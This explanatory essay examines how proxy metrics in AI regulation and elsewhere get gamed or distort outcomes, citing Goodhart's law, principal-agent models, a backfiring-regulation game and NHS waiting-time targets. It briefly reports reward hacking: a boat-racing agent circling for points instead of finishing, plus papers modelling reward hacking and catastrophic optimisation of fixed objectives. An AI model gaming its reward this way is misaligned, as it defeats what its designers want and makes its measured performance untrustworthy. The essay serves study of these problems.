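# Proxy metrics in AI regulation: how narrow safety targets can distort broader outcomes

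## What a proxy metric is and why regulators rely on them

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the outcome its makers want. For example, legislators want people to drive safely, but safe driving is hard to define and harder to measure, so they set a speed limit, such as 55 miles per hour, and have the police enforce it. People who make and apply rules for artificial intelligence (AI) also use proxies for safety, some better than others, such as the amount of computing that went into a model, a driverless car's crashes per mile, or the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses.

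A proxy will sometimes give the wrong answer, and the legal scholar Schauer (1991) built an account of legal rules on this fact in *Rules and the Rule of Law*. Legislators who set the minimum driving age at sixteen know that some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some seventeen-year-olds will not. A rule is over-inclusive when it applies to cases that its purpose does not cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose does cover. A 55 mph speed limit is both, because it prohibits a careful driver from doing 60 on a dry, empty highway but allows a driver to do 50 in thick fog. Schauer adds that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when drafted may fit badly in later circumstances that nobody had imagined.

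### Reasons for using a proxy

Legislators sometimes write a law's purpose directly into its text instead of using a proxy. The Sherman Act, the founding statute of American antitrust law, declares contracts and combinations in restraint of trade illegal. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, cites the act as proof that a rule can do without a proxy, but concedes that a proxy is often the better choice.

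Regulators use proxies partly because they are easier to enforce. A police officer enforcing a speed limit needs only a radar reading, while one told to "ensure safe driving" must weigh the weather, the traffic, the car and the driver, and then defend that judgement in court. Proxies also make enforcement more predictable, since a driver can check a speedometer but cannot check how a stranger will judge the drive. Schauer thinks that people overstate the argument from predictability, and puts more weight on how rules distribute power. An officer enforcing a limit of 55 may measure speeds and write tickets, but may not decide what speed is unlawful or which speeding drivers deserve to go free. How useful that restriction is depends on how much one trusts the officer.

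Proxies are also available sooner than the outcome a regulator cares about, which may take years to appear, or may appear only as an accident, when it is too late to prevent. But *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) points out that short-term quantities are much easier to measure than long-term ones and so tend to replace them. It gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, whose managers took cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a sign of lasting customer relationships. Under heavy pressure to raise the figure, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without the customers' consent.

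All these benefits depend on officials applying the proxy even where it fits badly. If the officer could waive the limit whenever a speeding driver looked safe, the rule would be "drive safely" again, with all its drawbacks. Schauer calls a generalisation that officials follow in this way "entrenched", and on this account a rule exists only so far as it is entrenched. Having a rule at all therefore means accepting some over- and under-inclusion. A few bad cases are not enough to make the case against a proxy. A critic has to show, for example, that the misfit is large or that it grows once the rule is in force.

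### Three roles a metric can play

How fast the misfit grows between a metric and the goal it stands for depends partly on the metric's role in the rule. A metric can be a trigger, which determines who the rule covers but not what they must achieve. For example, a law might apply only to AI developers whose models took more than a certain amount of computing to train. A metric can also be a pass mark, which determines whether a product or organisation complies, such as a speed limit or a cap on a car's exhaust emissions. Finally, a metric can define the harm. A statute might count an event as a catastrophe only above a certain number of deaths or a certain sum in damage.

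Each role gives people a different reason to game the metric, that is, to improve the measured number without improving the outcome it stands for. In *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska distinguish gaming from outright lying, much as tax lawyers distinguish avoidance from evasion. They recall a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, of a nail factory that met its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. The nail was real and no regulation forbade it, but it was not what the planners wanted.

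Pass marks invite the most gaming. Everyone under the rule has to meet them, usually repeatedly, and often knows in advance how the test works, so finding a cheap way to improve the score can save money. With a trigger, mainly those near the threshold are tempted, and getting under it may mean giving up something valuable, such as a more powerful product. But companies do get under it when a small redesign is enough. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, then modified two of its products to comply and went on selling the modified versions there. A year later the department announced a new rule to stop those sales too.

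A metric that defines the harm, such as a number of deaths, is harder to game before an event, because the surest way to keep the count low is to prevent deaths, as lawmakers intended. The pressure to game it comes afterward, when somebody must decide which deaths to attribute to the event and whether two accidents were really one. Hood and Piotrowska describe a similar practice in public finance, "creative categorization," in which officials use the looseness of ordinary language to place spending under whichever heading suits them. Even without gaming, harms below the threshold may get no attention.

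### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the general problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by steering a quantity that had moved steadily with it, such as a measure of the money supply. Thomas and Uminsky report that in most cases the relationship broke down once the bank adopted the quantity as a target. McIntyre (2000) repeats the standard explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, later chief adviser to the Bank of England, concluded that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (wording repeated in Goodhart 2006).

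Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about social statistics at around the same time, and possibly earlier. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his version. The more that decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples shows both effects. Superiors judged some police departments by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers responded by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the rate unreliable. Burglars could also earn lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some they had not committed, which corrupted the justice process itself.

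Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote that sentence, following the scholar Keith Hoskin, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. According to *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, she was referring to examination performance.

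The change of wording matters because Strathern's version condemns targets in general. Davies, in the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that Goodhart could hardly have meant that, given his job at a central bank. A thermostat targets the temperature it measures, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is succeeding. Goodhart also advised on New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, which *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, another post on the same site, calls the birth of modern inflation targeting. On Davies's reading, Goodhart's law concerns proxies for the internal states of complex systems, which nobody can observe directly, and the lesson is to target the thing one cares about wherever possible. Davies grants that this will not stop people from gaming the count.

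This narrower reading is more accurate, but it offers AI regulators little reassurance. No instrument measures a model's safety directly, as a thermometer measures temperature, so regulators usually have to rely on the kind of proxies that worried Goodhart. Goodhart's law, in the broad sense that is now common and adequate for most purposes, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are held accountable for their results on it.

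### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law describes a result but not its cause, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four causes. They imagine a regulator who has a goal, *G*, but can observe only a metric, *M*, and so accepts whatever scores above some threshold on *M*. They then ask how this selection affects the link between *M* and *G*.

They call the simplest failure regressional. Suppose that the metric equals the goal plus random noise:

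*M* = *G* + noise

Selecting for a high *M* selects partly for high *G* and partly for lucky noise. Suppose a city exempts its best-scoring restaurants from the next hygiene inspection. Scores average 70, true cleanliness and the luck of the day each account for half of the variance, and both follow a bell curve. Restaurants that score 90 then have an average true standard of 80, because half of their 20-point lead comes from luck. They are still cleaner than most, so the harm is modest, but selecting on any imperfect metric has this effect.

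Extremal failure is more serious. A proxy may track the goal well across the ordinary range but not at extreme values, either because the regulator simplified the relationship between them or because different factors matter most at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A building authority that uses gauge readings to predict storm damage will do well in ordinary weather. But if it uses the same readings to choose the most exposed sites for its strictest building standards, it relies on the gauges in the high winds where they are least reliable.

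In the causal case, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a planning authority might approve windmills wherever its map shows strong wind. The map may be correct at first, but windmills slow the wind, so if the authority approves enough of them in one district, the map will no longer be accurate there. Better data about the past would not have helped, because the map was accurate until the authority acted on it.

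The fourth mechanism is adversarial, meaning that people with their own aims respond to the metric. In the usual story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to kill them and collect the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. The reward gave the breeders their motive, but in other cases people already have one and act to improve the number they know the regulator will look at.

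These mechanisms often operate together, but distinguishing them is useful in practice because only the adversarial kind involves gaming. A regulator could catch every cheat and still face the other three, because lucky scores, extreme conditions and the side effects of the rule itself do not depend on dishonesty. Even when nobody cheats, a target can draw work away from whatever is not measured, and economists have modeled this effect formally.

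### Governance misspecification

Lawyers face the same problem when they draft statutes, where the proxy is as often a word as a number. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes its title from AI safety research, in which engineers distinguish between what they want a system to do, what they specify, and what the system does. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win the race but rewarded it for points, which were easier to build into the training. The agent scored far more by never finishing the race. It drove in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire.

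A law has three layers: its purpose, the written rule, and the rule's effect when officials and courts apply it. Governance misspecification occurs when the effect does not achieve the purpose because the written rule relies on a bad proxy. An imprecise rule can still be well specified, as with a speed limit of 55 that catches some safe drivers but makes the roads safer without imposing too great a burden.

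The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 fared worse. Record companies and the makers of taping equipment had argued for years over whether people could lawfully copy music at home. Congress settled the dispute by letting consumers make copies and adding a royalty to the price of digital copying equipment. It also wanted to prevent serial copying, the making of digital copies from copies. Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become a standard household appliance, and it wrote the act around them. The royalty applied to "digital audio recording devices", and a device met that definition only if it could copy "digital musical recordings". The act excluded from "digital musical recordings" anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, which included computer hard drives.

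The digital tape recorder never caught on, and less than six years after the act passed, it was obsolete. MP3 players came instead. When the record companies' trade association sued the manufacturer of an early one, the Rio, a federal appeals court ruled for the manufacturer. The Rio took its music from a computer's hard drive, so under the act's terms it did not copy digital musical recordings. The judges acknowledged that any manufacturer could now escape the act by passing the music briefly through a computer, and that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but they declined to read the text any other way.

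Schauer offers a reason why courts hesitate in such cases. A restaurant manager who admits a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" sign narrows an over-inclusive rule, and hardly anyone will mind. A manager who uses the same sign to turn away bears and pigs widens an under-inclusive rule, which looks much more like inventing a new one. Schauer warns that this contrast does not always hold. Where it does, a gap in a statute will tend to remain until the legislature amends the law.

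Drafters can also make a definition too broad. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the United States, defined an autonomous vehicle in a way that covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower definition.

### How developers train a language model

Several of the proxies in AI rules refer to steps in building a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and a program adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the error. The error on text that the developer has held back is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. In the next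 stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or fixing software, and the program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The racing boat learned by the same general method. Thomas and Uminsky point out that in this kind of training the measure is the target by definition, so developers run into Goodhart's law before regulators do.

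Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred million billion billion operations. For pretraining, the total rises with the size of the model and the amount of text, both of which the developer chooses in advance. The developer can therefore estimate much of the total before training begins, when no one can yet test what the finished model can do.

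## How one safety target can divert effort: three models

A company can meet a safety target honestly and still make its product less safe if it takes the staff and money from safety work that the target leaves out. The damage from this effort diversion depends on circumstances, such as whether the company's safety budget can grow, and formal models can be used to identify which ones matter.

### Measured and unmeasured tasks

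The standard model comes from the economics of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer and a worker whose job has several parts. It opens with the American dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Earlier models of incentive pay treated a job as a single task, so they could not represent the opponents' concern.

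In the new model, the worker divides effort among the tasks, and the work becomes more tiring as total effort rises. The employer cannot see the effort, only a noisy measure of some of the results, and pays a wage that rises with that measure. If only one of two tasks earns a bonus, and an hour on either is equally tiring, the worker drops the other task altogether.

Tasks can also be related in other ways. Suppose that the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best incentive on task 1 then depends on the difference

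*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The *C* terms describe the worker's costs, and their ratio is how much effort the worker takes away from task 2 for each unit added to task 1. If every extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from higher skills, the employer should subtract half of *B*₂ from *B*₁ before deciding how much to reward basic skills. With a high enough ratio, the best incentive is zero or even negative. But when work on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative, and rewarding the measured task helps both. For example, an AI developer that has to keep detailed logs to catch one kind of misuse can search the same logs for other kinds.

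Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract is a flat fee, because any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to focus entirely on speed. This result depends on contractors doing some careful work without a bonus for it. Similarly, a regulation can divert only the safety work that a company would otherwise have done voluntarily.

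A numerical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a company can work on four safety attributes, say security, reliability, privacy and resistance to misuse, and that the public benefit is the sum of the square roots of the effort on each:

benefit = √*e*₁ + √*e*₂ + √*e*₃ + √*e*₄

The square roots represent diminishing returns. A company with 100 units of effort does best to spread them evenly, 25 to each attribute, for a benefit of 20. Suppose a regulator requires 64 units on security, and the company splits the remaining 36 evenly, 12 to each of the other attributes. Security then contributes 8 and the others about 3.46 each. The company's total safety effort is unchanged, but the benefit to the public falls by 8 per cent, to about 18.4. A requirement of 36 units would reduce the benefit by less than 1 per cent, and one of 90 units would reduce it by about a quarter.

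Suppose instead that the company was spending only 10 units on each attribute, for a benefit of about 12.6. It meets the same requirement by adding 54 units to security and leaving everything else alone, and the benefit rises to about 17.5. The same rule can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the company adds effort or diverts it. A company can also do some of each without net harm. In this second case, it could cut the other three attributes from 10 units to 2.4 each before the rule did any net harm. In the first case, it would need to raise its total budget only from 100 units to 112 to get back to a benefit of 20.

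A fixed budget is therefore the pessimistic assumption. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that a worker can always work more, though doing so becomes increasingly burdensome. A fixed budget is most realistic over a few months, when a company cannot quickly hire more people with the right skills. Regulation also diverts less effort than a pay scheme, for two reasons. A company has no reason to go past a pass mark of 64, whereas a bonus for every extra point would keep drawing effort away from other attributes. Companies also face lawsuits and bad publicity over the attributes that a rule omits, which gives them a reason to keep working on those too. The best evidence on how much diversion happens in practice comes from hospitals and schools.

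Job design can also help. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A company could similarly give a regulated attribute its own team, but this protects the other attributes only if the company funds that team with additional money.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems themselves, with the developer as the employer. Unlike ordinary employers, developers can inspect the program that scores a system's behaviour during training. The paper uses this to derive an index that predicts, before release, which qualities a system will neglect and how badly. It also proves that evaluations cover a shrinking share of what matters as a system gains more tools. But the proof assumes that the number of things worth checking grows with the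 number of tool combinations, while evaluators' work grows at most in proportion to the number of tools.

### An optimiser with an incomplete goal

Unlike a worker, who gets tired, an AI system may go on optimising indefinitely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when such a system's goal is incomplete. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives the system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps raising its score on that proxy for as long as it can.

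Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, the system ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls.

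If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. This need not be a disaster. In the example, the loss stops once the omitted attributes reach zero, because pushing them lower frees no more resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives true utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of states that the resources allow and that are at least as good as *u* is compact. Here, this means roughly that a change carried far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or worse than *u*. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the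 converse, that if the set is not compact for some *u*, there is a proxy that omits an attribute but can be optimised without this result.

A smaller example shows what each condition does. Suppose the proxy counts *x* and omits *y*, that *x* + *y* cannot exceed 0, and that true utility is −e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*), so that each loss of an attribute reduces utility more than the last. At the start both are 0 and utility is −2. When the system has raised *x* to 1 by lowering *y* to −1, utility is −3.1. At 3 and −3 it is −20.1, and at 5 and −5 it is −148. If something prevents *y* from falling below −1, utility cannot fall below −3.1. If utility were simply *x* + *y*, the trades would do no harm, because each gain would exactly offset each loss. In regulation, other laws often set a lower limit on what the proxy omits. Privacy law, for example, limits how far a company can neglect privacy when it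 is under pressure to improve its security score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work, on the further assumption that returns diminish smoothly:

- **Hold the omitted attributes fixed.** If the system cannot change anything that the proxy leaves out, and the proxy weighs the remaining attributes correctly, every gain on the proxy is a real gain.
- **Update the proxy regularly.** Utility also rises if people keep replacing the proxy with one made of the attributes that currently matter most to them per unit of resources. The system must waste nothing, and must change the world slowly compared with the pace of the updates.
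- **Do both.** If each new proxy pairs the attribute that matters most with the one that matters least, and the system holds the rest fixed, the process converges on the best attainable state.

In policy terms, these amount to a ban on backsliding and a schedule of reviews. Both require someone to observe the attributes that the proxy omits. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that people usually use a proxy because they cannot observe those attributes.

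Neth's paper, forthcoming in a philosophy journal, starts from the worry that people distort a complex value when they replace it with a simple metric. Neth agrees that something often goes wrong, but does not think an imperfect fit is enough to condemn a proxy. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong as an answer.

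To see why it is too weak, suppose that people care equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, that neither can fall below zero, and that resources limit them to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The set of possible outcomes is compact. A society that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. If it started with 3 of each, the total of happiness and beauty has fallen from 6 to 4.25. But if it started with 2 of each, the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, so the proxy has helped. The condition is too strong because it excludes any world in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can do harm in such a world too.

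Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The premise already contains most of this conclusion, but a regulator can at least check it by asking, for each attribute a rule omits, whether a product with as little of it as possible would be worse than today's product, however well it scored on the rest. For security or privacy the answer is usually yes.

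Even then a proxy may be the better choice. In the example the best attainable total is about 6.64, so maximising happiness alone falls about 2.4 short. If measuring and pursuing the true value would reduce the total by more than that, people should accept the loss. Neth also suggests a modest remedy, which is to pursue the best available proxy until things start to get worse, then look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, though delayed effects and unrelated events can obscure even that.

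These theorems describe the long-run results of maximising. A company facing a pass mark normally stops once it passes, so the theorems apply better to a developer competing for the top of a ranking, and best to a powerful AI system. For such systems, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which pursuing almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes ends in catastrophe, if the system is capable enough. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and a system does valuable work if its designers limit its capabilities by the right amount.

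### When optimisation is useless and when it is harmful

A proxy can also fail because of measurement error. In the earlier example of restaurant inspections, luck followed a bell curve, and the restaurants with the highest scores were still cleaner than most. Other kinds of error are much more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same equation, in which the metric *M* equals the goal *G* plus an error, and examines the effect of selecting candidates with ever higher values of *M*. It calls Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless for the goal and strong when further selection is harmful.

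Which of them applies depends on how quickly the probability of an error declines as errors get larger. An error ten times the usual size practically never occurs on a bell curve, but under a power law even enormous errors occasionally occur. If errors follow a power law and the goal has an upper limit, as the true safety of a product might, an extreme score nearly always results from an extreme error. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal then rises at first, drops sharply, and ends up at the level random choice would give.

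Among candidates who score above a high cutoff, the worst can even get the highest scores. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass the cutoff. If errors follow a power law, those above a high minimum exceed it on average by an amount proportional to that minimum. Poor candidates who pass the cutoff therefore tend to exceed it by more than good ones do.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors have such heavy tails. If the metric and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-curve errors the risk is far lower. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximate formula, a metric with a correlation of 0.99 then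 remains useful down to roughly the best candidate in 50 billion. A regulator can therefore infer little about the top scorers from a high correlation in ordinary testing without also knowing how the errors are distributed. The metric also works very well at the top if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error.

All this assumes that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without this assumption, selection can drive the average value of the goal down without limit. This can happen when the error has its heaviest tails among the worst candidates, even if the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

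A follow-up by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They find that when both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, a link between the two does not change the outcome much. The metric becomes less and less informative among top scorers, but the goal keeps rising, a case they call benign. They also construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Maximising the metric then drives the goal to its minimum, and, surprisingly, does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. The outcome therefore depends on which candidates have the large errors as well as on the tail. Gaming could easily create the harmful pattern, because companies with unsafe products have the most to gain from an inflated score.

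Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on this work in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to argue that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems, because nobody can tell in advance where optimisation turns harmful. The premise is fair, but they also treat the harmful case as the plausible default, which the theorems do not establish. Whether harm is the default depends on the tails of real metrics' error distributions, which Majka and El-Mhamdi say still need to be measured.

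### A developer and a firm that adapts its model

AI products often pass through at least two companies. One develops a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A rule can then divert effort between companies as well as between tasks. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game in which the regulator first announces minimum levels of safety, or floors. The developer then brings the technology to safety level *β*₀, and the adapter raises it to a final level *β*₁. In the simplest version, safety is the only attribute, and the two companies' payoffs are

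developer: *U*_G = *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

adapter: *U*_D = (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Revenue is *r* per unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share *δ* of that revenue. Each company pays for its own safety work. The cost grows with the square of the amount of work, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how steeply it grows.

Suppose *r* is 2, both costs are 1, and each share is one half. Without a rule, the adapter adds 0.5 units of safety, because any more would cost more than it earns. The developer, expecting this, also contributes 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

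Now the regulator requires final safety of at least 0.9, below the 1.0 the companies were already achieving, and places the duty on the adapter alone. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 0.9 whatever the developer contributes. If the developer contributes nothing, the adapter does all the safety work, since a profit of 0.09 is still better than leaving the market. The developer then pays no costs and earns 0.9, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

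| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.9 on adapter | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Floor of 1.2 on adapter | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.6 on developer | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Floors of 0.6 on developer and 1.2 on adapter | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Any floor on the adapter between 0.75 and 1.0 backfires in this way. A developer that contributes nothing earns the floor, so it stops contributing once the floor exceeds the 0.75 it could earn by contributing. A floor just above 0.75 does the most harm, cutting safety by almost a quarter. Floors above 1.0 raise safety, but in this example they leave the adapter with no profit.

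Adding a floor for the developer prevents it from contributing nothing. With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 0.9 on the adapter, final safety returns to 1.0. Somewhat higher floors on both, as in the last row of the table, make the product safer and increase both companies' profits. This happens because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so without a rule both do less than would maximize their joint profit. They could promise each other to do more, but the adapter moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The floors make the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that some pair of floors has this effect for any division of revenue that gives each company a share.

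They prove that backfiring is equally general, but the size of the effect varies. The range of harmful floors shrinks as the adapter's share of revenue grows. In the model, the companies also negotiate their shares after the regulator announces the rule, and an adapter facing a profit of 0.09 would presumably ask for better terms. In one of their examples with negotiated shares, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

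The developer in this model also has unusually little to lose by cutting its safety work. Its revenue depends on the final product, and it faces no separate liability or loss of reputation for contributing nothing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a newer model of AI supply chains, makes this assumption explicit, on the ground that a provider does not fully control what other firms do with its model. If, in the example, each unit of the developer's own safety work also earned it more than 0.3 in reputation or avoided lawsuits, on top of the 1 it receives from revenue, the developer would keep investing and the floor of 0.9 would not backfire.

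Finally, the model treats safety as a single number that the regulator can measure perfectly. A safety floor can therefore backfire even when the metric is accurate, if the duty falls on the wrong company. Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 games with performance as a second attribute, and still found backfiring when the floor was just below the unregulated level of safety and fell mainly on the adapter. But using a single number for safety assumes that the adapter can make up for anything the developer leaves undone. Some safety work may be possible only while the developer is training the AI model, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data. An adapter could then reach 0.9 on the regulator's scale with a product that lacked this protection, and the actual loss of safety would be greater than the measured fall from 1.0 to 0.9.

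## Hospital waiting times and school test scores

In the 1990s and 2000s, governments set numerical targets for hospitals and schools, and researchers could use official records to track what later happened to the patients and pupils.

### Gaming in the English health service

The National Health Service (NHS) provides most health care in the United Kingdom and is funded by taxes. In the 1990s it was notorious for its waiting lists. From 2001, the government published annual ratings of zero to three stars for NHS organisations in England. The ratings drew on about 50 measures but depended most on a few key targets, including several for waiting times. Managers with poor ratings risked dismissal, while those with good ones gained more freedom from central control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and likens it to Soviet planning.

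The reported figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in a hospital emergency department. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3 per cent did. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40 per cent. After the government made this a key target for the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent.

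Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses falls gradually between the sixth minute and the ninth. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had rewritten times between eight and nine minutes. Services also had a lot of freedom to decide which calls the target covered. Some classed fewer than 10 per cent of their emergency calls as life-threatening, and others more than 50 per cent.

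Some hospitals also made patients wait outside in ambulances until emergency staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96 per cent of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had.

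The worst documented harm occurred at a large hospital that met its target for new eye appointments without falsifying records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. The multitask model predicts this kind of effort diversion.

In the investigations that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of the organisations examined had gamed their figures. Nobody audited the data systematically, so most of the evidence emerged by chance. Bevan and Hood conclude that the size of the real improvement is unknown. Their evidence shows that gaming was common and sometimes dangerous, but it cannot show whether patients were better or worse off overall, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the targets.

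### England compared with Scotland

Scotland provides a comparison with England because a single government set health policy for the whole United Kingdom until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. England then set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment and cut it in steps, from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005. Scotland kept an older guarantee of 12 months, published no waiting times for individual hospitals and did not threaten to dismiss managers.

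Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, measured how much waiting times changed in England and Scotland between the late 1990s and 2000–2004, then subtracted the Scottish change from the English one. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effects of constant differences between the countries and of changes common to both. It works only if waiting times in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the targets.

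Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days. The wait at the 90th percentile, which one patient in ten exceeds, fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits grew by about a day. In an earlier paper, *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) estimated that the share of people waiting more than a year fell by about 60 per cent. As far as the data show, English hospitals did not achieve this by neglecting other work. They admitted 11 per cent more patients for planned care, relative to Scotland, with no fall in emergency admissions and no change in how long patients stayed. The proportion of urgent cases admitted within two weeks declined in England, but the decline had begun before the targets.

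Deaths within 30 days of admission also fell by 0.33 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, from an average of 1.7 per cent. Among heart attack patients the difference was 2.1 points, from an average of 15.8 per cent. The waiting-time targets probably contributed little to this, since heart attack patients are not admitted from a waiting list. When Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals, those under the most pressure from the target had neither higher nor lower death rates than the rest. The targets therefore do not seem to have increased deaths among the patients whom hospitals treated, but there is little reason to think they reduced them.

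Propper and colleagues also found signs of gaming when they compared English hospitals. A hospital could pause the count of a patient's waiting time by suspending them from the list as unfit or unavailable for treatment, or it could remove patients from the list altogether. The study measured the pressure on a hospital by the share of its waiting patients whose waits would breach the target unless they were treated within three months. Each quarter, a hospital at the 90th percentile of pressure suspended about 70 more patients than one at the 10th percentile and removed about 180 more. It also admitted about 400 more patients.

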